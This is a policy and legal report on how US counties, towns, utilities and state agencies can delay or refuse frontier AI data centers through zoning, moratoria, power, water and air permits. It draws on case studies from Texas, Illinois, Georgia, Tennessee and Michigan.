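# Local zoning, utility and water permitting as indirect restraints on frontier AI training facilities in the United States

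## What must a frontier training site get permission for, and from whom?

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, are trained in data centers, where specialized chips run together for weeks or months to produce a single model. A data center needs land where the law allows it, a great deal of electricity, usually water for cooling, and permits for its generators' emissions. In the United States, counties, cities, utilities and state agencies control access to nearly all of these. Any of them can hold up a project by withholding what it controls, even though regulating AI is not its job, so the ordinary law of zoning, electricity and water has become an indirect restraint on AI development. Many counties and towns have recently imposed moratoria, which *Siting and Land Use* (Morton 2026) describes as temporary "time-outs" on new projects. In 2026 New York's governor ordered a statewide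 pause, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

A frontier training facility is a data center, or a group of linked ones, large enough to train the most capable models. Its size is usually measured by electric power. In late November 2026, three American sites topped the ranking by Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images and permits. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to the site figures, which are estimates. About four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,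 2026* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus is near the top of the range now but may soon be common.

### Where the power to refuse comes from

No federal statute creates a permit specifically for data centers. Ungovr's *United States*, a guide to data center siting law, describes federal law as overlays on siting decisions made by state and local governments. One overlay is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) jurisdiction over interstate transmission and wholesale power.

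The states' authority here is the police power, the general power to protect health, safety and welfare. The federal Constitution leaves this power with the states and does not mention local governments, according to the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power*, so a county or city has only the share its state gives it. The states delegated power over land use by statute. In 1922 the US Commerce Department issued a model zoning act under which a local legislature could divide its territory into districts and regulate what people build in each. All fifty states have adopted some form of it, according to *Death of Dillon's Rule* (Nolon, 2020).

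How far a locality can go beyond the wording of such a statute depends on the state. In states that follow Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state has expressly granted, those that the grant necessarily implies, and those essential to its purposes. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a locality has a power, courts hold that it does not. Under home rule, a state constitution or statute gives localities broad power over their own affairs, so they can act without specific authorization. The Tennessee Supreme Court has held that Dillon's Rule cannot limit home-rule municipalities.

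Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere, is a Dillon's Rule state. Nolon cites the city of Hampton, which tried to enlarge a protected area under a state law on Chesapeake Bay and lost in court because it had exceeded its powers. In 2024 JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, suggested that the legislature "expressly authorize" local governments to require sound studies before they approve a data center. A county in a home-rule state would probably not have waited for permission to require them. The legislature acted in 2026. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2209.5. Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026), a locality must now obtain a sound assessment before it rezones land or grants a special permit for a new site of 100 megawatts or more.

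This contrast can be overstated. The Brookings Institution paper *Is Home Rule the Answer* reported widespread confusion among officials about which states Dillon's Rule governs and what it means. Nolon lists forty states where the rule no longer applies to land-use regulation, though it may still apply to other local powers. He places Texas on the permissive side, and the state's supreme court has called local zoning power "undoubtedly broad". Yet according to Morton, the commissioners of Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause data center applications after hearing doubts about their legal authority. Whether a local government can refuse a project therefore depends on the powers its state has given that kind of government. The state can also withdraw those powers. West Virginia now forbids its counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way", according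 to The Regulatory Review.

### A one-gigawatt campus, step by step

Suppose a developer has an option on several hundred acres of farmland and wants to build a one-gigawatt campus there. The steps below follow the usual order, though the developer will work on several at once.

**Zoning.** A county's zoning ordinance divides land into zones and, in each zone, allows a use by right, allows it only by special permit, or prohibits it, as JLARC describes for Virginia. If the ordinance allows data centers by right, approval is what lawyers call ministerial. County staff check the plans against the ordinance and must approve them if they comply. The county cannot require more than the ordinance does, such as a wider setback from the property line. If data centers need a special permit, or are prohibited so that the land must be rezoned, approval is discretionary. The decision usually goes to elected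 officials, commonly after a public hearing, and they may weigh the project's merits, attach conditions to a permit, or refuse.

Farmland is rarely zoned for industry, and DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026) reports that large campuses typically require rezoning, special permits or other discretionary reviews. Officials can also use their discretion in a developer's favor. Loudoun County's board of supervisors approved a project called True North even though the county's planning staff had recommended denial because the area's long-term plan did not support data centers. JLARC, which describes the case, adds that there is no objective way to tell whether officials made the "right" decision on a given project.

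A county can also move data centers from one class to another. In 2025 Loudoun considered requiring a special exception in the last three districts that still allowed them by right, as JD Supra's *Recent Legislative and Local Actions Affecting Data Center Development in Virginia* reports. Such a change lets elected officials vote on projects that staff would otherwise have to approve, but it does not ban data centers.

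According to Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), rezoning in Maryland takes 12 to 24 months, followed by 12 to 18 months for a preliminary plan of subdivision and 6 to 9 months for a site plan. In the two later stages, planning boards and staff mainly check whether the design meets existing rules, so they have less room to reject the project itself.

**Environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major federal actions. A data center comes under it only through federal land, federal money or a federal permit, and Ungovr notes that most private projects on private land never come under it. Some states, including California, have their own review statutes, but Virginia has none that applies. The review is a study that informs somebody else's decision, so the labels "discretionary" and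 "ministerial" do not really fit it. Its length depends on which statute applies, if any.

If a stream crosses the farmland, the developer may also need wetland permits, which in Virginia the US Army Corps of Engineers and the state's Department of Environmental Quality typically issue jointly. The agencies require the developer to avoid damage where practicable and compensate for what remains. The federal permit also requires the developer to consider historic sites, which federal law does not otherwise require of most private projects. But JLARC found that a data center affects wetlands and stormwater about as much as a warehouse or shopping center of similar size, so these rules give officials little reason to single out data centers.

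For electricity, the developer needs a service agreement with the local utility. In Maryland, the utility and PJM, the regional grid operator, first study whether existing power plants and lines can carry the load. The developer then signs a master power agreement and makes financial commitments to the utility. The utility decides under terms that the state's utility commission regulates. It has less discretion than a local government has over a rezoning, but more than an official has over a purely ministerial approval. It has a duty to serve customers in its territory on reasonable terms, so it cannot refuse to serve the campus because the neighbors object, but it has considerable influence over when the power arrives and who pays for the new lines.

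Evidence on timing is thin, and three years is a rough guide at best to how long new power capacity takes to arrive. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, followed US counties from 2010 to 2024 and looked for new generating capacity after a county's first data center arrived. The study found little change for two years, but in the third year the estimate rose to about 1,620 megawatts, which Ma links to the usual time needed to build and connect a power plant. The confidence interval runs from minus 282 to plus 3,522 megawatts, so the result is compatible with no effect. The study also counted power plants, and a developer who finds spare capacity on the grid does not have to wait for a new plant.

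**Water.** A campus on the public supply needs the local water supplier to commit to serving it and the sewer authority to accept its wastewater. The supplier decides largely by its own practice, so it has some discretion. In Maryland, a developer who wants to draw directly from a river or aquifer instead needs an appropriation permit from the state's Department of the Environment, which must judge whether the source can bear the withdrawal. Discharges need separate approval. Any construction site of an acre or more also needs stormwater coverage, usually under a general permit with standard conditions that leaves officials little discretion.

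A data center needs air permits for the diesel or gas generators it keeps for power failures. State and local air agencies issue most of these permits under programs that meet federal minimum requirements, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. The median Virginia site has 35 generators, each about the size of a trailer, according to JLARC, and a one-gigawatt campus would probably need many more. The level of review depends on the site's potential to emit, which is usually far higher than its actual emissions. By default, agencies assume that an emergency generator runs 500 hours a year. If the site's total potential emissions cross a threshold, it is a "major source" and faces the strictest review.

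A developer can stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit, for instance on running hours, which makes the site a "synthetic minor source" (Gibson Dunn, *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*). The permitting agency applies numerical standards, so its decision is nearer the ministerial end, although it has real latitude in how it models the pollution. The developer must have the permit before building the equipment it covers. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting developers build the parts of a site that emit nothing while they wait for the permit (Gibson Dunn, *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*, 2026). EPA still listed the rule as a proposal on October 1.

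**Building permits.** The last approvals are the grading permit, which takes 2 to 3 months in Maryland, and the building permit, which takes 1 to 2 months. Local staff check the engineering plans against the building code and confirm that the state and federal permits are in place. These are the most clearly ministerial approvals, so a developer who reaches this stage with compliant plans can expect to build.

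If the five Maryland stages with a figure above ran one after another, they would take 33 to 56 months, with rezoning accounting for more than a third of that. These are one firm's planning figures for one state, and the firm, Rodgers Consulting, gives no durations for the power agreement or the air and water permits, any of which could take longest. Construction then takes 12 to 18 months for each building, and up to seven years for a large campus, according to JLARC. Opponents can also challenge an approval after officials grant it. In Ohio, they have two years to challenge a zoning approval on procedural grounds, according to DLA Piper.

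### Banning training and refusing a permit

Nobody in this sequence asks the developer what the computers will be used for. For sites of 100 megawatts or more, for example, the 2026 Virginia statute directs localities to consider sound at nearby homes and schools, and lets them study water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest. The assessment would be much the same whether the building trained a frontier model, answered chatbot queries or stored photographs.

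An outright ban prohibits the activity itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar now before Congress, would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. A state law on this model would make a training run unlawful in any building in the state, including existing ones, and its sponsors would have to defend it as a rule about AI.

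No state appears to have enacted a direct ban on training. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires annual outside audits (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*). The closest thing to a ban was in an earlier version of New York's act, which barred companies from deploying, though not from training, a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state proposals up to June 2026, found that the most burdensome approaches had failed, including a California bill with a shutdown requirement,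 which the governor vetoed in 2024.

When officials refuse a permit, they deny the building something it needs, for stated reasons such as noise, electricity costs or a falling water table. They may have no opinion about AI, and some would welcome the same campus two counties away. Training itself remains legal, so the developer can redesign the project, apply elsewhere, or run the training in a data center that already has its permits.

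## Can a county or town refuse to host one?

In most states, a county or town can refuse to host a data center if it has the legal power to do so and officials follow the required procedure. It can keep data centers out permanently through its zoning ordinance, or adopt a moratorium, which temporarily stops it from accepting or approving applications while it writes new rules. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratorium law in all fifty states, found that procedural defects are the most common reason courts invalidate moratoria. A county that never had the legal power to act is worse off, because it cannot fix the problem by starting again.

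### Keeping a use out through zoning

A local government can refuse data centers most completely by leaving them off the list of allowed uses in every zone. In June 2026, the city council of San Marcos, Texas, voted 4–3 to define data centers and make them ineligible everywhere within city limits (Katlyn Ma, *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*, 2026). Without a definition, a developer could argue that a data center is a kind of warehouse or light industry and is already allowed. The city had no proposals inside its limits at the time. Some states forbid exclusionary zoning, meaning zoning that leaves no place in a community for a lawful land use, so a town in one of those states may have to allow data centers somewhere.

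A county or town can deny a rezoning without adopting a new rule. Miami-based Hut 8 wants to build a 500-megawatt data center on farmland near Latham, Illinois, a village of 350 people with annual revenues of $291,000. The company offered the village between $8 million and $11 million a year for 15 years if it annexed and rezoned the site. The village president supported the plan, but after informally polling the trustees in July 2026 he concluded that it would fail, according to Illinois Times. The law generally favors officials who vote no. Since the Supreme Court's 1926 decision in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, courts have upheld a zoning classification if its validity is "fairly debatable".

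A locality can also allow data centers but set limits that few projects can meet. In March 2026 the commissioners of Hood County, Texas, cut the share of a large industrial site that buildings, parking lots and other structures may cover from 50 percent to 10 percent. A resident who helped write the rules told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the aim was to make them strict enough to keep out any more data centers. On 2,100 acres, the size of one campus proposed there, the change would reduce the area that structures may cover from 1,050 acres to 210, which is still enough for about nine million square feet of single-story building.

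A setback, the minimum distance between a building and the property line, restricts small sites the most. A 1,000-foot setback leaves about 247 buildable acres on a square 640-acre site, but only about 9 on a square 160-acre site. Noise limits at the property line work similarly, because sound fades with distance. A developer with enough money can satisfy these limits by buying more land, so they may only raise the cost of a very large campus.

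### A moratorium, from findings to replacement

Writing new zoning rules takes months, and developers who hear of them will hurry to apply under the old ones. A moratorium prevents that rush. It can take either of two legal forms. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centers from the permitted uses, and officials must adopt it through the same procedure as any other zoning change. A police power ordinance instead regulates the activity of building data centers. The procedure is simpler, but a court may strike the ordinance down if it decides the real subject is land use.

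In many states, a county or town must adopt a moratorium by ordinance, because only an ordinance can suspend an earlier one. Bommarito cites a South Carolina case in which the court struck down a moratorium on building permits because the city council had adopted it by a simple motion. But Georgia's supreme court has held that a temporary moratorium does not need an ordinance.

Loup County's *Resolution No. 2026-25* (2026), a draft from rural Nebraska, contains most of the usual parts. It also illustrates the confusion about form, since it is titled "Resolution" but uses "Ordinance" throughout its text. It opens with findings, which are the commissioners' reasons for acting. The commissioners are concerned that large data centers could make the electricity supply less reliable and require upgrades at ratepayers' expense, and that the county's zoning has no specific standards for the noise,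 cooling or siting of such facilities.

Judges treat a moratorium's findings as the main evidence of what officials were trying to do, and some states prescribe their content. In North Carolina, officials must state the problem, the alternatives they considered, the approvals they are suspending, the end date, and what they will do in the meantime. In California, they must find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. Of the 348 moratorium texts Bommarito analyzed, which included some for solar, wind and battery projects, only about one in five had the detailed findings courts expect, and 59 percent did not define the use they paused.

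The local government must then give notice and hold a hearing. Most states require a newspaper notice 10 to 30 days before the hearing, though some let officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing within 60 days. In Indiana, a plan commission usually handles these steps. Wabash County's *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) records that the commission notified interested parties, held a public hearing and certified its recommendation. A defect in the notice can invalidate a moratorium years after its adoption.

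A moratorium must also specify what it puts on hold. Loup County's draft would stop the county from accepting, processing or approving any application for a rezoning, special permit, site plan, building permit or similar approval for a data center of 65 kilowatts or more. A one-gigawatt campus would draw about 15,000 times that much power.

The Loup County halt would last 12 months or until permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. That length is typical, as the median in Bommarito's data is 365 days. State law often limits how long a halt can last. Utah caps the initial term at six months. Washington allows six months, or a year if officials adopt a work plan. California allows only 45 days at first, with extensions up to a total of two years.

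Loup County's commissioners could extend the halt repeatedly if they found each time that they reasonably needed longer to finish the rules. Repeated extensions can turn a pause into an undeclared ban. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and has since extended it several times. Courts expect officials to use the time to work on the rules. Minnesota's supreme court held in 1976 that a locality must act in good faith, proceed promptly with its study and then adopt rules quickly. North Carolina forbids an extension unless officials have taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" to finish.

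Exemptions determine which developers a moratorium affects. Loup County would process any application it had accepted as complete before the moratorium began, under the rules in force when the developer applied. It would also exempt repairs and equipment upgrades that do not increase electricity demand, and applicants could ask for hardship relief. Of the texts that Bommarito analyzed, 77 percent had no exemptions, which leaves room for developers to claim a vested right to finish under the earlier rules.

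The last part is the ordinance that replaces the moratorium, and it matters most to a developer because it has no end date. The Loup County draft directs planning staff to propose permanent rules to the commissioners as soon as practicable. Those rules could allow data centers under certain conditions, require a special permit for each one, or ban them. The National League of Cities has counted at least 28 cities and counties with data center ordinances, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

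### How many there are

Nobody has a complete count of local data center moratoria. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, identified 54 in a report of July 29, 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). At about the same time, the National League of Cities counted at least 76 local governments, but that count also included permanent bans and attempts that had failed or were still pending. The Brookings Institution cites at least 100.

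Bommarito's April 2026 count of 222 moratoriums is the largest because it covers solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining as well as data centers, which account for the majority. His paper describes all 222 as enacted, but his online dataset, also called *Moratorium Nation* (2026), lists 148 in force, 24 pending or proposed, and 50 that had expired or that officials had replaced or rescinded. At least 112 of the 222 therefore concern data centers, so the Brookings figure is about what one would expect for data centers alone if ended and pending measures count.

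The two lower figures are almost certainly too low. A Georgia Tech tracker counted almost 40 Georgia local governments that had approved some form of moratorium. Bommarito reports 34 Michigan communities with data center moratoria by April, and Nebraska Public Media's *Twelfth Nebraska county temporarily bans data centers* (2026) put that state's total at 12 in July. These three states alone total about 86, though some of the measures may have ended. The League itself describes its list as incomplete.

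Local measures are becoming more common, though their total number is less certain. Of the 213 measures that Bommarito could date, officials adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, and that most of the measures were pauses to write standards, not outright bans. The totals are a poor measure of how much computing capacity the moratoria delay, because a pause in a town that no developer has approached counts the same as one that stops a gigawatt campus.

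### Permanent bans and Montgomery County's pause

In mid-2026, the National League of Cities listed three permanent bans, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. The list did not include San Marcos. A permanent ban has no end date, but a later council can usually repeal it as it would any other zoning rule. A locality has to adopt the ban through the full procedure for amending its zoning, and cannot defend it in court as a short pause for study. Monterey Park is a built-up suburb of Los Angeles, where a developer would struggle to find several hundred acres for a frontier training facility even without the ban.

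In mid-2026 the council of Montgomery County, Maryland, voted unanimously to halt permits for large data centers for 18 months and to amend the county's zoning to define and temporarily prohibit them. A data center counts as large if its electricity demand is at least 25 megawatts. The county adds up the demand of grouped facilities, so a developer cannot avoid the restrictions by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. The restrictions leave room for modest data centers but cover anything on the scale of a frontier training facility.

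The pause covers every project without a building permit, according to S&P Global. A developer could therefore have spent years on rezoning and site plans and still have to wait. Council members said they wanted state and county studies of the effects on electricity rates, the Potomac River and nearby communities before they wrote permanent rules.

### Hill County: a county without the power

Texas gives its larger cities broad zoning power but generally withholds it from counties, apart from a few special areas such as Padre Island. In effect, Dillon's Rule still governs Texas counties, so a county that wants to pause construction must find a statute that lets it. Franklin County asked the state's attorney general whether it could impose a moratorium on solar farms, and *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) found no statute that specifically authorized one. Counties can regulate traffic and vehicle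 weights on their roads and enforce existing public health laws, but a court would likely reject a broader moratorium based on those powers. Attorney general opinions do not bind courts, and this one considered only the statutes cited by the county and one of its commissioners.

On May 12, 2026, commissioners in rural Hill County, North Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on data center construction in unincorporated areas, the land outside any city. On May 27 a developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court, seeking $100 million. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a 1,235-megawatt project, which would rank with the largest AI sites now operating in the country.

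RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), which gives only one side's account, alleges that the county attorney told the commissioners before the vote that they had no legal authority to enact a moratorium. Shane Brassell, the county judge (in Texas, the head of the county's governing body), allegedly said "it's illegal" and then voted for the moratorium. Brassell had earlier signed a letter confirming that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit.

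RCM Hill had relied on that letter to keep its place in a queue for electricity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, was about to study large projects together in a one-time process called Batch Zero. To take part, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary approval required locally, which was easy in a county that required none. According to the complaint, the moratorium made the attestation impossible, and missing the July deadline would have delayed the project by a year or more. Talks with potential tenants and investors also stopped. If the complaint is right about the rule, even a short moratorium that a court later strikes down can delay a project for far longer than the moratorium lasts.

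On June 4, the county's commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium and adopt a checklist of requirements for developers, which Brassell said draws its authority from several state statutes (The Texas Tribune, *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit*, 2026). He still called the moratorium a success because some less desirable projects had left the county. RCM Hill withdrew its suit in July, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward its legal fees, according to KXXV, a local television station.

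No court ruled on whether the county had the power to impose the pause. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), wrote that the quick repeal "appears to validate" the claim that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. But a rural county facing a $100 million claim has reason to settle even a case it might win.

Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was more favorable to the county. When the county adopted the pause, he told The Texas Tribune that Texas had no good test case, and that the county was on "good grounds" because the moratorium had an end date and officials wanted to study risks to health and safety. Those reasons suggest the moratorium was reasonable, but RCM Hill mainly objected that a Texas county cannot adopt one at all, and the attorney general's 2023 opinion supports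 the developer on that point.

Hood County may provide the test case. Its commissioners voted down two moratoria, then adopted the 10 percent coverage limit. They later revoked their approval of an 862-acre campus called Fort Spunky because the local water utility had refused to supply it. The commissioners rely partly on a 1999 state law that gives the county special powers to protect a local lake's watershed. The developer sued, arguing that the county could not deny the project over water.

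In July 2026 a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit in which developers sought automatic approval of two other projects, so the county could keep reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The county has also asked the attorney general whether the watershed law allows a moratorium. It was still waiting for an answer in August (Love, 2026, *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign*).

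Texas counties have less power than cities to refuse data centers, and developers have noticed. A Texas Tribune analysis found that only 12 percent of the state's existing data centers are in unincorporated areas, compared with nearly half of the planned ones. San Marcos can ban data centers within its limits, but developers have proposed at least two just outside them, in unincorporated Hays County. The county's commissioners could respond only with a nonbinding resolution.

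### Logan County: a skipped procedure

Hut 8 also needs approval from Logan County, Illinois, for its data center near Latham. On May 19, 2026, the county board voted 6–4 for a 12-month moratorium on data center applications. In mid-June Hut 8 wrote to county officials that the board had adopted it improperly, and threatened legal action. Two days later the state's attorney, Bradley Hauge, the county's own legal adviser, told the board that the moratorium was not binding. According to Illinois Times, the moratorium should first have gone to the Zoning Board of Appeals for an advisory vote and then to public hearings. An earlier 60-day moratorium had also skipped the advisory vote, but nobody had objected.

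The board could in principle have readopted the moratorium by following the proper steps. But on the day of Hauge's advice, it also voted 5 to 6 against an ordinance that would have set standards for data centers on noise, water use, setbacks and eventual removal. The county therefore had no moratorium or rules specific to data centers when its zoning officer accepted Hut 8's applications as complete on June 29.

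Even so, the project did not go forward. At the end of July, Hauge found technical errors in the applications. Hut 8 disagreed, but the county postponed the applications until September at the earliest. The company was also still seeking a rezoning or a conditional permit, and the board could deny either one. Losing a moratorium therefore hurt Logan County less than it hurt Hill County, which had no zoning.

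### State laws that change the answer

By Bommarito's count, thirteen states expressly authorize moratoria by statute. Officials in those states don't have to prove that they have the power, but they must follow the statute's terms on findings, hearings and duration. Elsewhere, the power to impose a moratorium can depend on the type of local government. In Michigan, cities can rely on home rule under the state constitution, while townships have only the powers the legislature gives them, in this case the power to adopt interim zoning.

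Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow local moratoria. Virginia's supreme court held in 1975 that Fairfax County could not stop accepting site plans, because the zoning statutes gave it no such power. Two years later it struck down Greene County's attempt to get a similar result through temporary zoning unrelated to the permanent plan. Loudoun County, the world's largest data center market, concluded that a blanket moratorium would be unlawful, so it turned to special exceptions. Bommarito found no moratoria in Virginia despite intense demand for sites. Elected officials in Virginia can still refuse a rezoning or a special exception.

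Texas has also put limits on its cities. House Bill 2559, passed in 2025, restricts indefinite municipal moratoria on certain kinds of development, and a 2023 law bars cities from adopting local laws that contradict state law. Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator, plans to challenge the San Marcos ban under both. The city can answer that the ban is a permanent zoning change, not a moratorium, but a court may decide that a ban with no end date is what the legislature meant to prevent.

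West Virginia's House Bill 2014 of 2025 goes furthest in barring local limits. It exempts certified data center projects from local zoning, noise ordinances, building permits and inspections, though they must still meet the state building code. A county there therefore cannot block a certified project by denying a rezoning or special permit.

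## What happens when a local decision is challenged in court?

A developer can sue a county that refuses its project, and neighbors can sue a county that approves one. In either case, judges uphold a zoning decision if it is "fairly debatable", which leaves officials to decide whether a data center is a good idea. A developer therefore has to sue on other grounds, such as federal claims about interstate commerce, or arguments that it had already earned the right to build, that the zoning unlawfully excludes a whole kind of business, that officials treated it unfairly, or that the government owes it compensation.

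By August 2026 a few developers had begun to sue over denials, bans and moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The suits against Hill County, Saline Township, DeKalb County and Nashville have not yet produced a final ruling on whether the refusals were lawful. Hill County and Saline Township both gave way within five weeks of being sued.

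### Vested rights in DeKalb County and Nashville

A county can normally change its zoning at any time, and the new rules bind everyone who has not yet built. A developer with a vested right can finish under the old rules, but states differ on when that right arises. In many states the developer needs a valid building permit and must also have started construction or spent heavily in reliance on the permit. Washington State applies the rules in force on the day the developer files a complete permit application.

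Georgia protects some developers who have no permit. Its supreme court held in *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981) that an owner can acquire a vested right by spending substantial sums in reliance on the existing ordinance and on zoning officials' assurances that a permit would be issued. The county must then issue the permit even if it has since changed the ordinance.

Shadowbox Studios, a film studio company, is relying on assurances of this kind. It wants to build a data center of more than a million square feet on 155 acres beside its studio in DeKalb County, near Atlanta. In August 2026 it sued the county for $30 million, alleging that officials had told it for three years that it could build there. WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026) quotes a planning department email cited early in the complaint. In the email,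 the department acknowledged that the county's 2015 zoning ordinance did not list data centers, but said it considered them closest to "communications" uses, which the ordinance allowed by right in two industrial districts.

Shadowbox's lawyer, Simon Bloom, says there were three such confirmations, all in writing. He also says the company spent $37 million developing the land before the county adopted its moratorium, according to 95.5 WSB's *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026). If he is right on both points, the company has a good argument that it relied on the county's confirmations.

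It is less clear whether the planning department had the authority to give those assurances. WSB-TV notes that the county's elected commissioners never approved them, and Georgia's courts do not protect a developer who relies on a permit that the ordinance forbade officials to issue. The case may therefore depend on how the ordinance treated uses it did not list, such as data centers. If planning staff were entitled to decide which listed use a data center most resembled, they were applying the ordinance, and Shadowbox could rely on their answer. But if the ordinance prohibited all unlisted uses, only the commissioners could grant what the staff had promised.

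In September the county's Zoning Board of Appeals upheld the denial of Shadowbox's plans. One member, Eric Hubbard, said the dispute over the moratorium belonged in the courts, where the suit is still pending. The moratorium now runs through the end of March 2027. A second company says county leaders also promised it could build a data center, according to WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center* (2026). A ruling for Shadowbox could therefore make more than one project possible.

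The dispute in Nashville is about timing, because DC BLOX, a developer based in Atlanta, applied for permits before the city adopted its first data center rules. In July 2026 the company paid $23 million for about 23 acres next to the Nashville Zoo. At the end of that month the Metro Council, the legislature of the combined city and county, adopted the rules, which bar large data centers within half a mile of sensitive places such as zoos.

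Because the old rules did not mention data centers, the city's zoning administrator had to fit the project into another category. He first classified it as an office, then changed that to a warehouse on July 17 after seeing floor plans, calling it "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers". The site's zoning allowed both uses. According to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026), he concluded that Tennessee law required the city to review the application under the rules in force when DC BLOX filed it.

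The zoo and a council member, Courtney Johnston, appealed to the city's Board of Zoning Appeals. The zoo's representative, a former zoning administrator, argued that a right vests only when the city issues a building permit. DC BLOX had no permit, and the city had rejected its site plan in June. The company's lawyer answered that DC BLOX was claiming a right to the use of the land, not to a building, and that this right vested when it applied. Johnston objected that a developer could then "draw a snowman on a piece of paper", call it a site plan and be safe from any later change in the law.

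The board ruled for the zoo on December 3 (Montesinos, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*, 2026) in a unanimous vote (The Nashville Focal, *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo*, 2026). The chair complained that the state law was "weirdly written", and the board's members were not judges, so a court might well read the law differently. DC BLOX can appeal to the county's chancery court but had not decided whether to (The Nashville Focal, *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*, 2026).

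Both projects are much smaller than the largest AI campuses. But a frontier training facility risks more under a rule that vests rights late, because its building permit comes only after years of other approvals.

### Exclusionary zoning in Saline Township

Saline Township, Michigan, is a farming community of about 2,200 people. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center campus, now a $7 billion project for Oracle and OpenAI. On September 10 the township board voted 4 to 1 against the rezoning. The project conflicted with the township's master plan, and the treasurer said the fire department and emergency services were not equipped for it.

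Two days later the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued, alleging exclusionary zoning. Michigan's zoning statute forbids a local government to prohibit a lawful land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it in the community or the surrounding area. The local government has a defense if it has no suitable location for the use.

The township had an industrial zoning class, I-1, that would have permitted a data center. But no land was zoned I-1, and the township's future land use map did not set any aside for it. The developer's lawyers called the classification "mere window dressing" in their complaint, as Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reports.

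David Landry, a municipal lawyer who was to represent the township on behalf of its insurer, told residents that the plaintiffs had shown evidence that the use was legal and that there was a need for it, The Sun Times News reported. He also said the surrounding area might include all of Washtenaw County. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that he told a meeting an exclusionary zoning claim is hard to defeat "unless there's a severe impact on your infrastructure".

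The township might have argued that demand for AI computing does not by itself show that Washtenaw County needs a campus, since a company can train a model hundreds of miles from the people who will use it. No judge considered that argument, because the township settled.

In October the board met in closed session for two hours and voted 4–1 to accept a consent judgment. This is a settlement that a judge approves and enters as a court judgment, so the court can fine a party that breaks its terms. It allowed the campus to go ahead even though the board had refused to rezone the land. The parties filed it on October 15, five weeks after the board rejected the project. The developer still needed electricity, and state utility regulators handled its power contracts separately.

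In return, Related Digital accepted conditions that the township might not have been able to impose. It may build on only 250 of the 575 acres and may not expand. It may not use water for cooling, must keep noise to 55 decibels, and must fund the site's eventual removal. It also agreed to pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects, Planet Detroit reported. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, said the township would not have had these protections if it had lost in court. Planet Detroit reported that he also warned that even if the township had won, somebody might still develop the land later, possibly as a data center.

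A consent judgment is also hard for outsiders to undo. In 2026 a neighbor, Kathryn Haushalter, asked the court to let her join the case so she could try to have the judgment set aside. She argued that it amounted to a conditional rezoning, which the township's ordinance forbids, and that the board had never approved the final text in a public vote. The township conceded that the minutes of the closed meeting contained an error, according to The Sun Times News (2026). The judge denied her request, but she and other residents had already filed a separate complaint against the township, Planet Detroit reported.

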